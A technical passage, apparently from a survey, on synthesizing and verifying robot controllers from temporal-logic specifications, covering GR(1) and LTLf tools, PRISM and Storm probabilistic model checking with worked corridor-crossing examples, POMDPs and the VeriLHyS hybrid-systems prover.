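Under LTLf, the formula describes finite runs, so a deterministic finite automaton can recognize them. Four states are enough here: "go to b", "return to a", "done" and "failed". The robot wins by reaching "done", where it can stop. The solver starts from the accepting states and repeatedly adds every state from which the robot can force the game into the set. This computation uses one loop instead of the three nested loops that GR(1) needs, and it takes time linear in the size of the game. The automaton's size can still be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so LTLf synthesis has the same worst-case complexity as LTL synthesis.

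*Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) describes a related fragment, co-safe LTL, in which every satisfying run has a finite prefix that guarantees satisfaction whatever follows. Co-safe formulas also translate into finite automata, but they cannot use G. LTLf allows G, which there means "until the task ends".

Assumptions need more care than in GR(1), since GF ¬h constrains only the last step of a finite run. Writing the specification as F ¬h → task is worse. If a person is in the crossing at the first step, the robot can stop immediately, which makes the assumption false and satisfies the specification without the robot moving. It is better to make the assumption a rule of the game that limits the environment's moves. If nobody may stay in the crossing for more than three steps in a row, the robot can always finish the delivery within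 ten steps, whereas the GR(1) assumption GF ¬h gives no such deadline.

Current tools differ mainly in when they build the automaton. LydiaSyft builds automata for parts of the formula, combines them and then solves the game with BDDs. Nike and Spot's `ltlfsynt` solve the game while they construct it, so they can stop early. SYNTCOMP has a separate LTLf track, whose rankings are a better guide to these tools than the LTL results.

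### TuLiP, Slugs, Spectra and LTLMoP

| Tool | Input | Output | Link to robot software |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuLiP | Python: a model of the robot and GR(1) formulas | State machine as a Python object | Finite models of continuous motion; planning over a short horizon |
| Slugs | Text file with one section for each part of GR(1) | List of states, or BDDs | Interactive mode that other programs can call |
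| Spectra | Its own language, with integers, arrays, counters and patterns | State machine, or BDDs | Java interface for running the controller |
| LTLMoP | Structured English and a map of regions | Automaton that LTLMoP runs itself | Connects propositions to sensors and actions |

TuLiP is the natural choice if the specification has to cover the robot's continuous motion. Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and colleagues describe it in *TuLiP* as a Python toolbox that combines finite abstraction, synthesis and receding horizon planning. It passes the game to a separate solver, and TuLiP's *Source code for synth* lists interfaces to gr1c, gr1py, omega and Slugs. In the GitHub discussion *about the slugs interface*, a developer warned that the team had not been actively maintaining the Slugs interface. The latest code change was from November 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Temporal Logic Planning toolbox*,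 which last checked the project in April 2025.

Slugs is a small C++ program that researchers extend with plugins. One plugin penalizes waiting, so that a robot does not stand at a closed door when another route is open. Another minimizes the cost of reaching the next goal. The Slugs input format is tedious to write by hand but easy for a program to generate, so Slugs suits projects in which another program writes the specification.

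Spectra is the most convenient of the four for writing specifications, because it runs inside the Eclipse editor and has the most debugging tools. In its developers' tests, it was slower than Slugs on small specifications and faster on large ones. Both tools still appear in research. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) used Slugs to build controllers and took benchmarks from Spectra's collection.

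LTLMoP is the most complete tool for turning written instructions into robot motion. Tumova and colleagues note that users can write goals in structured English. However, its code was written for Python 2, which lost official support in 2020, so a new project should expect to spend time porting it.

### Finding out why no controller exists

Unrealizable specifications are common. Third-year students at Tel Aviv University used Spectra to program Lego robots in 2015 and 2017. Their teachers collected 227 versions of the specifications, of which 43 were unrealizable. Many students wrote rules as if they were programming, such as "if there is no cargo, drive forward" and "if there is an obstacle, turn". These rules conflict when there is an obstacle and no cargo. There were fewer conflicts when students stated what the robot must achieve and avoid, and left the choice of action to the tool.

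Spectra can search for an unrealizable core, a set of guarantees that is unrealizable on its own but becomes realizable if any one of them is removed. If we delete the assumption GF ¬h from the crossing specification, one core contains four guarantees: the robot does not start in b, it cannot jump from a to b, it keeps out of an occupied crossing, and it visits b infinitely often. The goal GF a is not in this core, so weakening it would not make the specification realizable.

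Spectra can also return a counterstrategy, which is a winning strategy for the environment. For specifications larger than the crossing's, the counterstrategy can have too many states to read. Spectra can therefore produce a condensed version, annotated with conditions that explain how the environment wins, and let the engineer play against the environment.

Spectra can propose assumptions that rule out the environment's winning strategies. For the crossing, both GF ¬h and G ¬h ("nobody ever enters the crossing") would make the specification realizable, but only someone who knows the building can reject the second.

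Software can learn assumptions and guarantees together from logged runs. GR1Mine, a tool by Kouteili and colleagues, fixes the GR(1) form in advance and uses a SAT solver to fill in the conditions. Under the learned specification, good runs must satisfy the guarantees whenever they satisfy the assumptions, and bad runs must satisfy the assumptions and violate a guarantee. Given 20 good and 20 bad runs per benchmark, GR1Mine found a realizable specification for each of the 60 GR(1) benchmarks within three minutes. A general LTL learner found formulas for 33 of the benchmarks, and three of those formulas were unrealizable.

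Those benchmarks describe hardware, and the runs were only six steps long. Half of the runs were generated using the original specification, whereas a robot's log is recorded without it. A realizable result may also differ from the original specification, so a learned assumption is best treated as a suggestion to check against further logs.

### Controllers that make the assumptions false

A robot that can prevent an assumption from holding may satisfy its specification without doing its job. Suppose the engineer replaces GF ¬h with GF(¬h ∧ a), which means that the crossing is free infinitely often while the robot is in a. The robot could then satisfy the specification by crossing once and staying in b forever, because the assumption fails if the robot never returns to a.

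*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows Slugs producing such a controller. Two robots share a maze of three by two cells whose walls force both through the middle column. The controlled robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. The specification assumes that the other robot visits the lower left and upper right corners infinitely often, so that robot cannot block the middle forever.

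A sensible controller would wait for the other robot to pass and then take its turn, but the one from Slugs blocks the other robot. It waits until the other robot has moved to the upper part of the maze, then drives the controlled robot to the lower left corner and keeps it there. If the other robot doesn't start moving at once, the controlled robot parks in the middle passage instead. In both cases the other robot can no longer visit both of its corners, so the assumption is false and the controlled robot has no further obligations.

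Also adding the assumption to the robot's goals does not help, because A → (G ∧ A) is equivalent to A → G. Majumdar and colleagues instead require that after every finite run, the environment still has some way to satisfy its recurring assumptions. LTL cannot express this requirement because it concerns the choices that remain open, not a single run. Their algorithm adds a fourth nested loop to the usual three and keeps the quadratic bound. On the maze, it produces the controller that takes turns.

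Engineers can also catch the problem earlier with Spectra, which checks whether the robot could force the environment to break its assumptions and reports a minimal set of assumptions responsible. Slugs has a plugin, based on *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015), that looks for controllers that help the environment meet its assumptions. The simplest precaution is to write assumptions that mention only inputs. The original crossing is safe because nothing the robot does can affect h. This precaution is not possible in the maze, because the other robot's legal moves depend on which cell the controlled robot occupies.

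### How large a mission can be

| Problem | Size | Synthesis time | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot patrolling a map (Slugs) | 4 goals, 2 of them on request | 0.13 s | 1,015 states |
| The same, minimizing travel cost (Slugs) | same | about 15 s | 3,315 states |
| Student robots and simulations (Spectra) | 4 to 87 propositions | under 5 s to about 1 min | up to 2⁷⁰ states, stored as BDDs |
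| Bus arbiter | 10 clients | about 1.5 hours | circuit about 100 times larger than a handwritten one |
| Bus arbiter | 12 clients | 21 hours | not stated |

The Spectra times are the teachers' impressions from ordinary laptops, not systematic measurements. The final specifications of the Lego robots had a median of about 30 propositions in 2015 and 45 in 2017.

The form of the controller can be more limiting than synthesis itself. The students first translated their controllers into Java, one state at a time, and the Java compiler rejected programs with thousands of states. They then switched to controllers stored as BDDs, which a small computer on the robot evaluated at each step. Spectra can also compute each move when the robot needs it, without building the controller.

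None of these projects used a large team of robots. The bus arbiter of Bloem and colleagues, which shares one communication channel among several clients, is a reasonable stand-in for robots sharing a crossing. Going from 10 to 12 clients made synthesis about 14 times slower. Deciding whether a controller existed took only a small fraction of the time, and most of the rest went into building it. The tool dates from 2011 and a current one would be faster, but this growth suggests that synthesis for large teams could still be slow.

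Two robots on a 100-cell map have 10,000 joint positions, which is already a problem for a controller stored as a list of states. Binary decision diagrams can handle many more states when the robots' rules have a regular structure, so the limit is not a fixed number of robots.

When a single controller for the whole team becomes too large, the robots need separate controllers, each with assumptions about what the other robots will do. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* gives an algorithm that constructs these assumptions automatically when the robots' goals are jointly achievable. It proves that ordinary GR(1) assumptions are sometimes not enough, because the robots' goals can depend on one another circularly. For example, robot 1 may promise to clear the crossing only if robot 2 keeps clearing the loading bay, while robot 2 promises the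 reverse, so both can stay still without breaking their promises. The algorithm avoids this circularity with nested games, in which an assumption applies only under stated conditions.

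## Computing probabilities and optimal policies

A reactive synthesis tool treats every uncertain event as a move by an opponent. If the robot's wheels can slip, the opponent can make them slip in the crossing just as a person arrives, so the crossing specification becomes unrealizable. An MDP instead gives each slip a probability, and a probabilistic model checker computes the highest probability of satisfying the formula that any policy can achieve. PRISM and Storm are two of the most prominent probabilistic model checkers.

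### The crossing with slipping wheels

Suppose that each attempted move fails with probability 0.1, leaving the robot where it is. A person is in the crossing with probability 0.2 at each step, independently of the past. Here is the model in the PRISM language, which both tools read:

```
mdp
const double fail = 0.1;
const double person = 0.2;

module crossing
  pos  : [0..2] init 0;      // 0 = a, 1 = c, 2 = b
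  h    : bool init false;
  turn : [0..1] init 0;      // 0 = person, 1 = robot

  [] turn=0 -> person:(h'=true)&(turn'=1) + 1-person:(h'=false)&(turn'=1);
  [stay]  turn=1 -> (turn'=0);
  [right] turn=1 & pos<2 -> 1-fail:(pos'=pos+1)&(turn'=0) + fail:(turn'=0);
  [left]  turn=1 & pos>0 -> 1-fail:(pos'=pos-1)&(turn'=0) + fail:(turn'=0);
endmodule

label "a" = pos=0;
label "b" = pos=2;
label "clash" = turn=0 & h & pos=1;
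```

The variable `turn` splits each step in two, so the robot sees h before it moves. A clash means that the robot and a person are both in the crossing after the move. The model has 12 states. This query asks for the best probability of the full requirement:

`Pmax=? [ (G F "a") & (G F "b") & (G !"clash") ]`

### From a formula to a reachability problem

The tool first translates the formula into a deterministic automaton. The three-state automaton for the crossing works here if we add a fourth state for runs that contain a clash. The product of this automaton and the MDP has at most 48 states. Because the automaton is deterministic, each run of the robot matches exactly one run in the product, with the same probability.

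The tool then looks for end components. An end component is a set of states, each with at least one permitted action, such that every possible outcome of a permitted action stays in the set and the permitted actions make every state in the set reachable from every other. A policy can therefore keep a run inside the set forever and, with probability 1, make it visit every state in the set infinitely often. Conversely, under any policy, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1.

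An end component is accepting if the agent can stay in it forever while meeting the automaton's acceptance rule. For a Rabin pair, the tool deletes the states that may occur only finitely often, finds the maximal end components among the rest, and keeps those that contain a state that must recur.

What remains is a reachability problem. Let x(s) be the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component from state s. It is 1 inside such a component and 0 in states that cannot reach one. Everywhere else,

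x(s) = max over actions α of Σ P(s, α, s′) · x(s′),

where P(s, α, s′) is the probability that action α leads from s to s′. The tool solves these equations for all states together. For a minimum probability, it can maximize the probability of the negated formula and subtract the result from 1. A Markov chain has no actions to choose, so the maximum disappears. Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, gives the same reduction to reachability for that case.

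The optimal policy moves the robot toward an accepting component using actions that attain the maximum probability of reaching one, then keeps it visiting the required states there. The policy uses the automaton's state as its memory. PRISM exports such a policy with `-exportstrat`. Its manual recommends the induced-model or graph format for LTL because these also show how the memory changes.

If the wheels never slip, the crossing has an accepting end component. The waiting controller never leaves this component and keeps visiting both ends of the crossing, so it satisfies the specification with probability 1.

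This component no longer exists once the robot can slip. Suppose the robot is in c, a person has arrived, and it is the robot's turn. Staying causes a clash for certain, and moving in either direction causes one with probability 0.1. Any end component that contains the crossing therefore also contains a clash, and an end component needs the crossing to contain both a and b. So no end component is accepting, and the maximum probability is 0.

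### What an answer of zero conceals

The best policy for a single crossing is still the waiting controller, which now retries after a slip. Let v be the probability that a crossing leads to a clash. Once the robot is in c, there is a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 that a person appears and the robot slips in the next step. With probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, the robot slips while nobody is there and faces the same risk again. So v = 0.02 + 0.08v, which gives v = 0.02/0.92, or about 0.022.

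| Crossings | Probability of no clash |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.978 |
| 2 | 0.957 |
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000000003 |

Because the requirement is for infinitely many crossings, any risk of failure that does not shrink over time, however small, reduces the probability of satisfying it to 0. A robot whose wheels slip once in a billion moves scores 0, the same as one that fails often. Every policy attains the maximum probability of 0, including one that drives into an occupied crossing, so the tool may return any of them.

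Checking the parts separately is misleading here, although it helped to locate a fault in ordinary model checking. The maximum probability is 1 for avoiding clashes forever, because the robot can stay in a, and also 1 for patrolling forever, because the robot can ignore people, but no single policy achieves both.

A useful query has to set an end to the task or a price on failure. For the following examples, the model needs a counter n, which increases when the robot reaches the end it must visit next, and a reward that counts clashes:

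| Question | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can it make ten crossings without a clash? | `Pmax=? [ !"clash" U n=10 ]` | 0.80 |
| Can it reach b and return without a clash? | `Pmax=? [ !"clash" U ("b" & (!"clash" U "a")) ]` | 0.957 |
| How few clashes can it average over 100 crossings? | `R{"clashes"}min=? [ F n=100 ]` | 2.2 |

The first query bounds the number of crossings, which makes the model up to 11 times larger because it must track the value of n. The second is a co-safe formula whose truth is decided once the robot is back in a. The third counts clashes, on the assumption that they will happen. PRISM and Storm also accept step bounds such as `F<=20` to limit duration. In this model, 20 transitions are ten steps of the robot.

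These queries also help set hardware requirements. For a 99% chance of 100 safe crossings, a move can fail at most about once in 2,000 attempts.

A query that minimizes only the expected time finds a policy in which the robot ignores people. This policy takes 2.2 steps per crossing on average, compared with 2.5 for the waiting controller. Requiring the trip to be free of clashes does not fix the query, because every policy here risks a clash and PRISM defines the expected time to reach a goal as infinite if the probability of reaching it is below 1.

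One remedy is to add a penalty, measured in steps, for each clash. Waiting becomes optimal once the penalty exceeds about 1.4 steps; below that, the optimal policy sends the robot into the occupied crossing. The engineer can instead use a multi-objective query, which optimizes one quantity subject to a limit on another. A 5% limit on the chance of a clash would allow one round trip but not a third crossing. However, models of patrolling robots usually have nontrivial end components, and D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, warn that current multi-objective tools can return inconsistent results on such models.

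### LTL and PCTL in the two tools

Both tools also support PCTL, a branching-time logic that attaches a probability to each temporal operator separately. The LTL query `Pmax=? [ F ("b" & F "a") ]` gives one probability for the whole trip to b and back to a. To check the PCTL formula `P>=0.9 [ F ("b" & P>=0.9 [ F "a" ]) ]`, the tools first find the states from which every policy reaches a with probability at least 0.9. They then check whether every policy reaches one of those states in b with probability at least 0.9. PCTL does not allow F directly inside G, so it cannot express the probability of GF a ∧ GF b.

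PRISM supports LTL, and the more general logic PCTL*, but not for every model:

| Model or method | Formulas allowed inside P |
|---|---|
| Markov chains and MDPs | Any LTL formula |
| The same with interval probabilities | Any LTL formula |
| Partially observed MDPs | A single F, G or U, without a step bound |
| Probabilistic timed automata | A single F, or U with one of the three engines |
| Simulation | A single operator |

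PRISM has no table of all the valid combinations of properties, models, and methods, according to a reply its developer Dave Parker gave to a user (Parker and Goldman, 2025). The manual gives the restrictions in the section on each model type.

By default, PRISM builds its automata with a version of ltl2dstar, which produced much larger automata than Rabinizer in the comparison by Sickert and colleagues. The `-ltl2datool` option replaces it with an external translator such as Spot or Rabinizer. For MDPs, the replacement must produce a deterministic automaton with Rabin or generalized Rabin acceptance.

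Storm's LTL support is easy to overlook because its *Properties* page describes only PCTL and its continuous-time relative CSL, although the home page lists LTL. According to Storm's *Releases*, version 1.6.4 added LTL to the engine that stores models as sparse matrices. The user has to build Storm with Spot or supply another translator. The same version can also export policies with memory, according to Storm's *Changelog*. Storm had reached version 1.13.0 by May 2026, so older descriptions of it as lacking LTL are out of date.

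Storm also has a Python interface, which makes it easier to examine a policy after computing it. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a children's board game in which players collect fruit before a raven arrives. The best policy wins with probability 0.63. Applying this policy to the MDP induces a Markov chain, and querying that chain shows that the policy collects all the cherries with probability 0.77. A policy designed to collect them all achieves 0.91. An engineer can use the same method to find out how long a safe policy takes, and COOL-MC applies it to policies learned by an agent.

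### Model size, time and memory

According to its manual, PRISM's default engine can usually handle 10 million to 100 million states on an ordinary PC. The engine stores the transitions as a decision diagram but keeps the values in an ordinary list, with one eight-byte number per state. For 100 million states, each list takes 0.8 gigabytes, and value iteration normally needs two lists.

| Method | Approximate size | Main limit |
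|---|---|---|
| Sparse matrix (PRISM) | 1 million to 10 million states | Memory for every transition |
| Hybrid, the default (PRISM) | 10 million to 100 million | Memory for the list of values |
| Decision diagrams only (PRISM) | Up to 10 billion or 100 billion in some case studies | Needs a regular model with few distinct probabilities |
| Sampling (modes) | Billions | Statistical error, and it may miss the best policy |

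On the earlier 100-cell map, a model with three robots fits easily within the default engine's usual range. A model with four robots is at the top of that range, and its product with a four-state automaton can exceed it.

Decision diagrams can greatly reduce the storage a regular model needs. The board game model of Volk and colleagues has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions, and Storm stores the transitions in a diagram with 946 nodes. Merging states that behave identically removes 95% of the states. A robot model with a separately measured slip rate for each cell would probably compress much less, because it contains many distinct probabilities and few identical states.

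Whether Storm or PRISM is faster depends on the model and the engine, although Storm's developers emphasize its speed. Engineers can now compare the two tools directly on the same model. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) introduces a binary file format that PRISM has supported since version 4.10 and Storm since 1.12. The format stores the model's states and transitions, so neither tool has to rebuild the model from its description.

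Sampling avoids storing the states. About 18,400 simulated runs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the model. This works for a Markov chain, but an MDP also needs a policy. PRISM's simulator picks actions uniformly at random and prints a warning, so its result for a `Pmax` query is the probability under a random policy.

The modes simulator, which D'Argenio and colleagues extend, samples many policies instead. It represents each policy by a 32-bit number and chooses actions by hashing that number together with the current state, so it doesn't need to store a table of actions. The best policy it finds gives a lower bound on the maximum, with statistical confidence. It cannot give an upper bound in finite time, because a better policy may remain unsampled.

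### Wrong answers from stopping too early

Value iteration, the default method for MDPs in PRISM, starts with x(s) = 0 outside the target and repeatedly applies the equation for x(s). The values rise toward the correct answer but may never reach it, so the program needs a stopping rule. Stopping when the values hardly change does not guarantee that the error is small.

Suppose a parked robot shuts down cleanly with probability 0.0000005 at each step and develops a fault with the same probability. By symmetry, the shutdown comes first with probability 0.5. Value iteration gives the following results:

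| Stopping rule | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change below 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.0000005 |
| Relative change below 10⁻⁶ | about 693,000 | 0.25 |
| Upper and lower bounds within 10⁻⁶ | about 13.8 million | 0.5 |

PRISM uses the relative rule by default and reports an error after 10,000 rounds. A user who raises this limit to avoid the error would get the wrong answer, 0.25, in this example.

The third rule, interval iteration, runs a second computation that starts from 1 and falls toward the answer, and it stops when the two values are close. A robot in an end component can always stay there, so the upper value is computed from itself and never falls below 1. The standard solution is to collapse each end component into a single state before starting.

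Optimistic value iteration, available in Storm, iterates from below and then tests a candidate upper bound slightly above the result. If another iteration raises none of the candidate's values, the candidate is a valid upper bound. Otherwise, the algorithm continues from below and tests a new candidate.

PRISM prints an error margin marked "estimated" after value iteration and a guaranteed margin after interval iteration, which the option `-ii` selects. When Volk and colleagues relaxed the precision in Storm from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, the computed probability of winning the board game was 0.58 instead of 0.63.

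Both tools also have an `--exact` option, which uses fractions instead of rounded numbers. Storm warns that this can take much longer. In PRISM, exact computation on MDPs covers reachability and until formulas, including the ten-crossings query, but not general LTL. The answer of 0 for the infinite patrol doesn't need these precautions because it follows from which transitions are possible, without any rounding.

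### Probabilities estimated from data

The probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 need a source, such as test data. Suppose the robot slipped in 100 of 1,000 trial moves, and a camera detected a person in 200 of 1,000 independent observations. The usual 95% confidence intervals are 0.081 to 0.119 for the probability of a slip and 0.175 to 0.225 for the probability of a person being present.

An interval MDP uses these ranges in place of single probabilities. In PRISM, the move to the right becomes

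`[right] turn=1 & pos<2 -> [0.881,0.919]:(pos'=pos+1)&(turn'=0) + [0.081,0.119]:(turn'=0);`

The query `Pmaxmin` then finds the best policy for the least favorable probabilities in the ranges, and `Pmaxmax` finds the best policy for the most favorable. The resulting probabilities of ten crossings without a clash are 0.74 and 0.86, compared with 0.80 earlier. Two 95% intervals are both correct with probability at least 90%, so 0.74 holds with about 90% confidence. A model with hundreds of estimated probabilities needs wider intervals for the same confidence. The data must also come from conditions like those the robot will meet, since trials on a dry floor are weak evidence for how it will behave on a wet one.

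Small uncertainties can matter more than the choice of policy. Volk and colleagues let the probability of each die result in the board game vary between 5/36 and 7/36, instead of fixing it at 1/6. The best probability of winning then ranged from 0.43 to 0.80.

Estimating the slip rate as exactly zero is especially dangerous. If the robot never slipped in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.003. The infinite patrol has a probability of 1 if the model's slip rate is zero, but 0 if the rate is positive, and no finite number of trials can show which is correct. The ten-crossings query is much less sensitive, with a probability of about 0.994 even at a slip rate of 0.003.

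If the engineer has no estimates at all, the agent has to learn from experience instead.

### When the robot cannot see the state

All the policies above assume that the robot can observe whether a person is in the crossing. If the robot has no camera, a policy can depend only on what the robot has observed and done so far, and the model becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Without the camera, the chance of entering an occupied crossing is 0.2 each time, and the maximum probability of ten crossings without a clash falls from 0.80 to 0.09.

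That calculation is easy because past observations reveal nothing about the next person. Usually, past observations help the robot infer its current state, so it has to maintain a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. A finite model can produce infinitely many beliefs, so a program cannot list them all.

In general, no algorithm can decide whether some policy for a POMDP reaches a goal with probability above a given threshold. If the robot observes nothing, its policy is a fixed sequence of actions, but the belief after those actions consists of probabilities with unlimited digits. These digits can store the memory of an arbitrary computer program, and the actions can update them as the program runs. A POMDP can then be built in which a policy exceeds the threshold only if its actions describe a correct run of the program that halts. An algorithm for the threshold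 problem would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. With a fixed deadline the problem is decidable, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare.

Tools therefore compute bounds. PRISM approximates the space of beliefs with a grid and returns an interval that contains the answer. A finer grid can narrow the interval but takes more time and memory. Storm explores part of the belief space. Volk and colleagues tested it on a version of the board game in which somebody secretly steals fruit before the game starts. Both bounds came to 0.660, compared with 0.666 for a player who sees everything. The computation took significantly longer than for the ordinary MDP.

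For a POMDP in PRISM, the engineer must encode a longer LTL task by hand, adding the automaton's state as a variable and asking for the probability of reaching "done". PRISM also requires the target, and any condition to maintain on the way, to be observable. In the crossing without a camera, "clash" depends on the hidden value of h, so the engineer must declare "clash" as an observation. This does not help the robot complete the task, because the run has already failed by the time the robot observes a clash.

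## Robots with continuous dynamics

So far, we have modelled the corridor robot with three positions. A real robot's position, heading and speed change continuously, so a model of its motion has infinitely many states. One way to verify such a model is to prove facts about the motion and pass them to an ordinary model checker. Synthesis tools usually divide the space of positions and speeds into cells and treat each cell as one state of a game.

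### Hybrid automata

A hybrid automaton combines a finite set of modes, such as "following" and "overtaking", with real-valued variables, such as position and speed. In each mode, the variables follow that mode's differential equations and must stay within a region called the invariant. Each switch between modes has a guard, which determines when the switch is possible, and may reset some of the variables.

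LTL formulas can refer to modes and to regions, such as "less than 2 metres from the wall". A step is then a stretch of time in which no proposition changes. Splitting such a stretch in two does not change the motion, so the operator X has no fixed meaning. The definition in *VeriLHyS*, by Battista, Tonetta and Zampedri, omits X.

A run has to cover all of future time. If a model has no such run, every LTL formula is vacuously true of it, even a contradictory one. Suppose a ball's first bounce lasts one second and each later bounce lasts half as long as the one before. The ball bounces infinitely often within two seconds, and the model does not define what happens afterward, so it has no runs.

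Checking LTL on hybrid automata is undecidable in general, because a real number can encode a program's memory, as with POMDPs. Most tools for hybrid systems, including SpaceEx, Flow* and CORA, therefore focus on safety and reachability, which concern whether the system can enter a given region, often within a time limit. The theorem prover KeYmaera X can also prove temporal properties, but according to Battista and colleagues it offers very little automation for LTL.

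### How VeriLHyS proves an LTL formula

VeriLHyS, a 2026 tool from FBK, accepts general LTL formulas and automates the proof. One of its benchmarks models a car overtaking a slower vehicle, using the car's position x relative to that vehicle, its forward speed v, and its sideways position and speed. The car stays in the mode "standard" until x = −50, in "overtaking" until x = 60 and in "standard after" until x = 200. It then returns to "standard" with x reset to −50 or less, as if approaching another vehicle. In every mode, v tends toward 10 and the invariant keeps it above 0.1.

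The requirement GF standard means that the car never gets stuck partway through the maneuver. While the car is overtaking, −x falls at a rate of more than 0.1 and can't go below −60. The car has 110 units to cover, so it must leave the overtaking mode within 1,100 time units (at its usual speed, it needs about 11). A quantity like −x, which keeps falling at no less than some fixed rate, is called a descent function. The same function works in the other two modes, so the car has to leave every mode it enters. Since the modes follow one another in a cycle, the car returns to "standard" infinitely often.

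VeriLHyS looks for four kinds of evidence and turns each into LTL facts:

| Evidence | What it shows about the motion | Resulting fact |
|---|---|---|
| Descent function | A quantity falls at a minimum rate in mode q | The system leaves q again and again, or eventually leaves region Z for good |
| Lyapunov-like function | A quantity that is never negative tends to zero in mode q | The same, for a region Z where the quantity stays above some positive value |
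| Barrier function | A quantity cannot rise from zero or below to above zero in mode q | From the region where it is zero or below, the system cannot enter the region where it is positive before leaving q |
| Reachable set | An enclosure of every possible position over the next 10 time units | The system passes through certain regions in a certain order |

In LTL, the first fact is GF(¬q ∨ G ¬Z). In the overtaking mode, Z can be the whole strip from −50 to 60. The car is always in Z while overtaking, so the fact reduces to GF ¬overtaking.

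A wrong certificate would invalidate the proof, so VeriLHyS checks each one. For Lyapunov-like functions, a numerical optimizer finds a candidate and an SMT solver checks it. An SMT solver is a program that decides logical formulas containing arithmetic. Numerical optimization worked poorly for descent functions, so the SMT solver searches for those directly. CORA computes the reachable sets.

The tool then builds a finite model with one Boolean variable for each mode and each region. The regions come from the formula, the starting conditions and the level sets of the Lyapunov-like functions, and the user can add more. SMT solvers work out which regions overlap and which can follow one another. Finally, nuXmv uses this finite model to check whether the facts together imply the requirement.

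If the check succeeds, VeriLHyS returns "true" and every run of the hybrid automaton satisfies the formula. Otherwise it returns "unknown". Unlike a counterexample from a discrete model checker, this result does not show that the robot can violate the formula, because its real motion may rule out the violating run for a reason the tool did not find.

### Results and the proposed ARCH benchmarks

The table shows results for several of the benchmarks, run on a 12-core computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. Where several settings worked, it gives either a typical time or the fastest.

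| Benchmark | Variables | Modes | Property proved | Time | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 4 | 1 to 3 | Eventually stays in the final mode | 11 to 18 s | varies |
| Car drivetrain | 10 | 4 | A condition on the order of modes | about 105 s | Reachable sets |
| Overtaking | 4 | 3 | Three, including GF standard | 151 s | Converting reachable sets to LTL |
| Multiple choice, largest version | 2 | 16 | Eventually stays near a target | 26 min | Reachable sets |
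| Navigation | 4 | 25 | Returns to a region infinitely often | 6.8 h | Model checking |

The navigation problem involved 37 regions and 222 LTL constraints. It took 24,459 seconds to run, of which nuXmv's check took 23,915, or 98%. LTL formulas are usually short, but here the constraints become part of the formula, and those derived from reachable sets had an average size of 2,256. Battista and colleagues found that running time was more closely related to the complexity of the constraints than to the number of regions on the other benchmarks too.

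The choice of regions can decide whether a proof succeeds. On a two-variable system that circles an obstacle, VeriLHyS could not prove either of two properties until the user supplied 11 regions. It then proved both in three to seven minutes. The navigation proof needed 14 user-supplied regions. For the overtaking car, VeriLHyS proved one of three properties in 27 seconds with its default settings. It proved all three with an option that also tracks where each region ends up after a mode switch, which nearly doubled the number of regions.

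Battista and colleagues say they report only successful verifications, so their results do not give a success rate. In their detailed tables, "False" means that one setting of the tool failed to prove a property, not that the property is false. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *Benchmarks* also lists four properties on which the tool returns "unknown" or runs out of time, one each for the bouncing ball, circle, drivetrain and rendezvous models.

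*SpaceEx Hybrid Models with LTL Properties* (Battista, Tonetta and Zampedri, 2026) proposes a suite of 11 models for ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for hybrid-systems tools. The suite extends SpaceEx's file format with tags for the starting mode, the starting region and the LTL formula, so developers of other tools can reuse much of their existing input code. The only published results so far are from VeriLHyS, so they can't yet be compared with another tool's. According to EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026), the competition's 2026 categories included linear and nonlinear dynamics, neural-network controllers, theorem proving and falsification, but not LTL.

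Anyone who tries the suite should start from the model files. The paper gives x = 50 as the point where the overtaking car pulls out, but the model file has −50. If the car pulled out at 50, it would drive through the slower vehicle first.

### From continuous motion to a finite game

VeriLHyS checks a system that already has a controller, whereas a tool that builds a controller needs a finite game. Yin and colleagues describe a simple method for robots whose dynamics matter little. It splits the floor plan into triangles or other regions and uses low-level controllers designed to drive the robot from any point in one region to the next region. The mission planner then works only with the regions. Its guarantee holds only if the low-level controllers always complete their moves.

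A grid abstraction takes the dynamics into account. Suppose the corridor is 10 metres long, region a is its first 2 metres and region b is its last 2. At each step the robot can try to move 1 metre left or right, or to stay where it is, and its actual movement differs from the command by up to 0.2 metres. It has to patrol a and b without leaving the corridor.

Dividing the space into cells half a metre long gives 20 cells. The edges of a and b fall on cell edges, so the same propositions hold at every position in a cell.

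The tool finds every possible successor of each cell. For example, a robot between 3.0 and 3.5 metres that moves right ends up between 3.8 and 4.7. This range touches the three cells between 3.5 and 5.0, so the abstraction lists all three as successors. For nonlinear motion, the tool computes a region that is certain to contain every possible end position. The region may be larger than necessary, which adds successors the robot cannot reach.

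The controller comes from solving a game in which, in each round, the robot chooses a command and the environment chooses one of the listed successors. The GR(1) algorithm finds a winning strategy in which the robot moves right until it is in b, then left until it is in a, and repeats.

The strategy is a table with 40 entries, one for each combination of cell and next goal. At each step, the refined controller measures the robot's position, finds the cell that contains it and carries out the command listed for that cell and the next goal.

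The abstraction is sound if the pairs of a position and the cell containing it form a feedback refinement relation. This relation has two conditions:

- Every command that the abstraction allows in a cell is available at every position in that cell.
- If a command can take the robot from some position in the cell to a new position, the abstraction lists the new position's cell as a successor.

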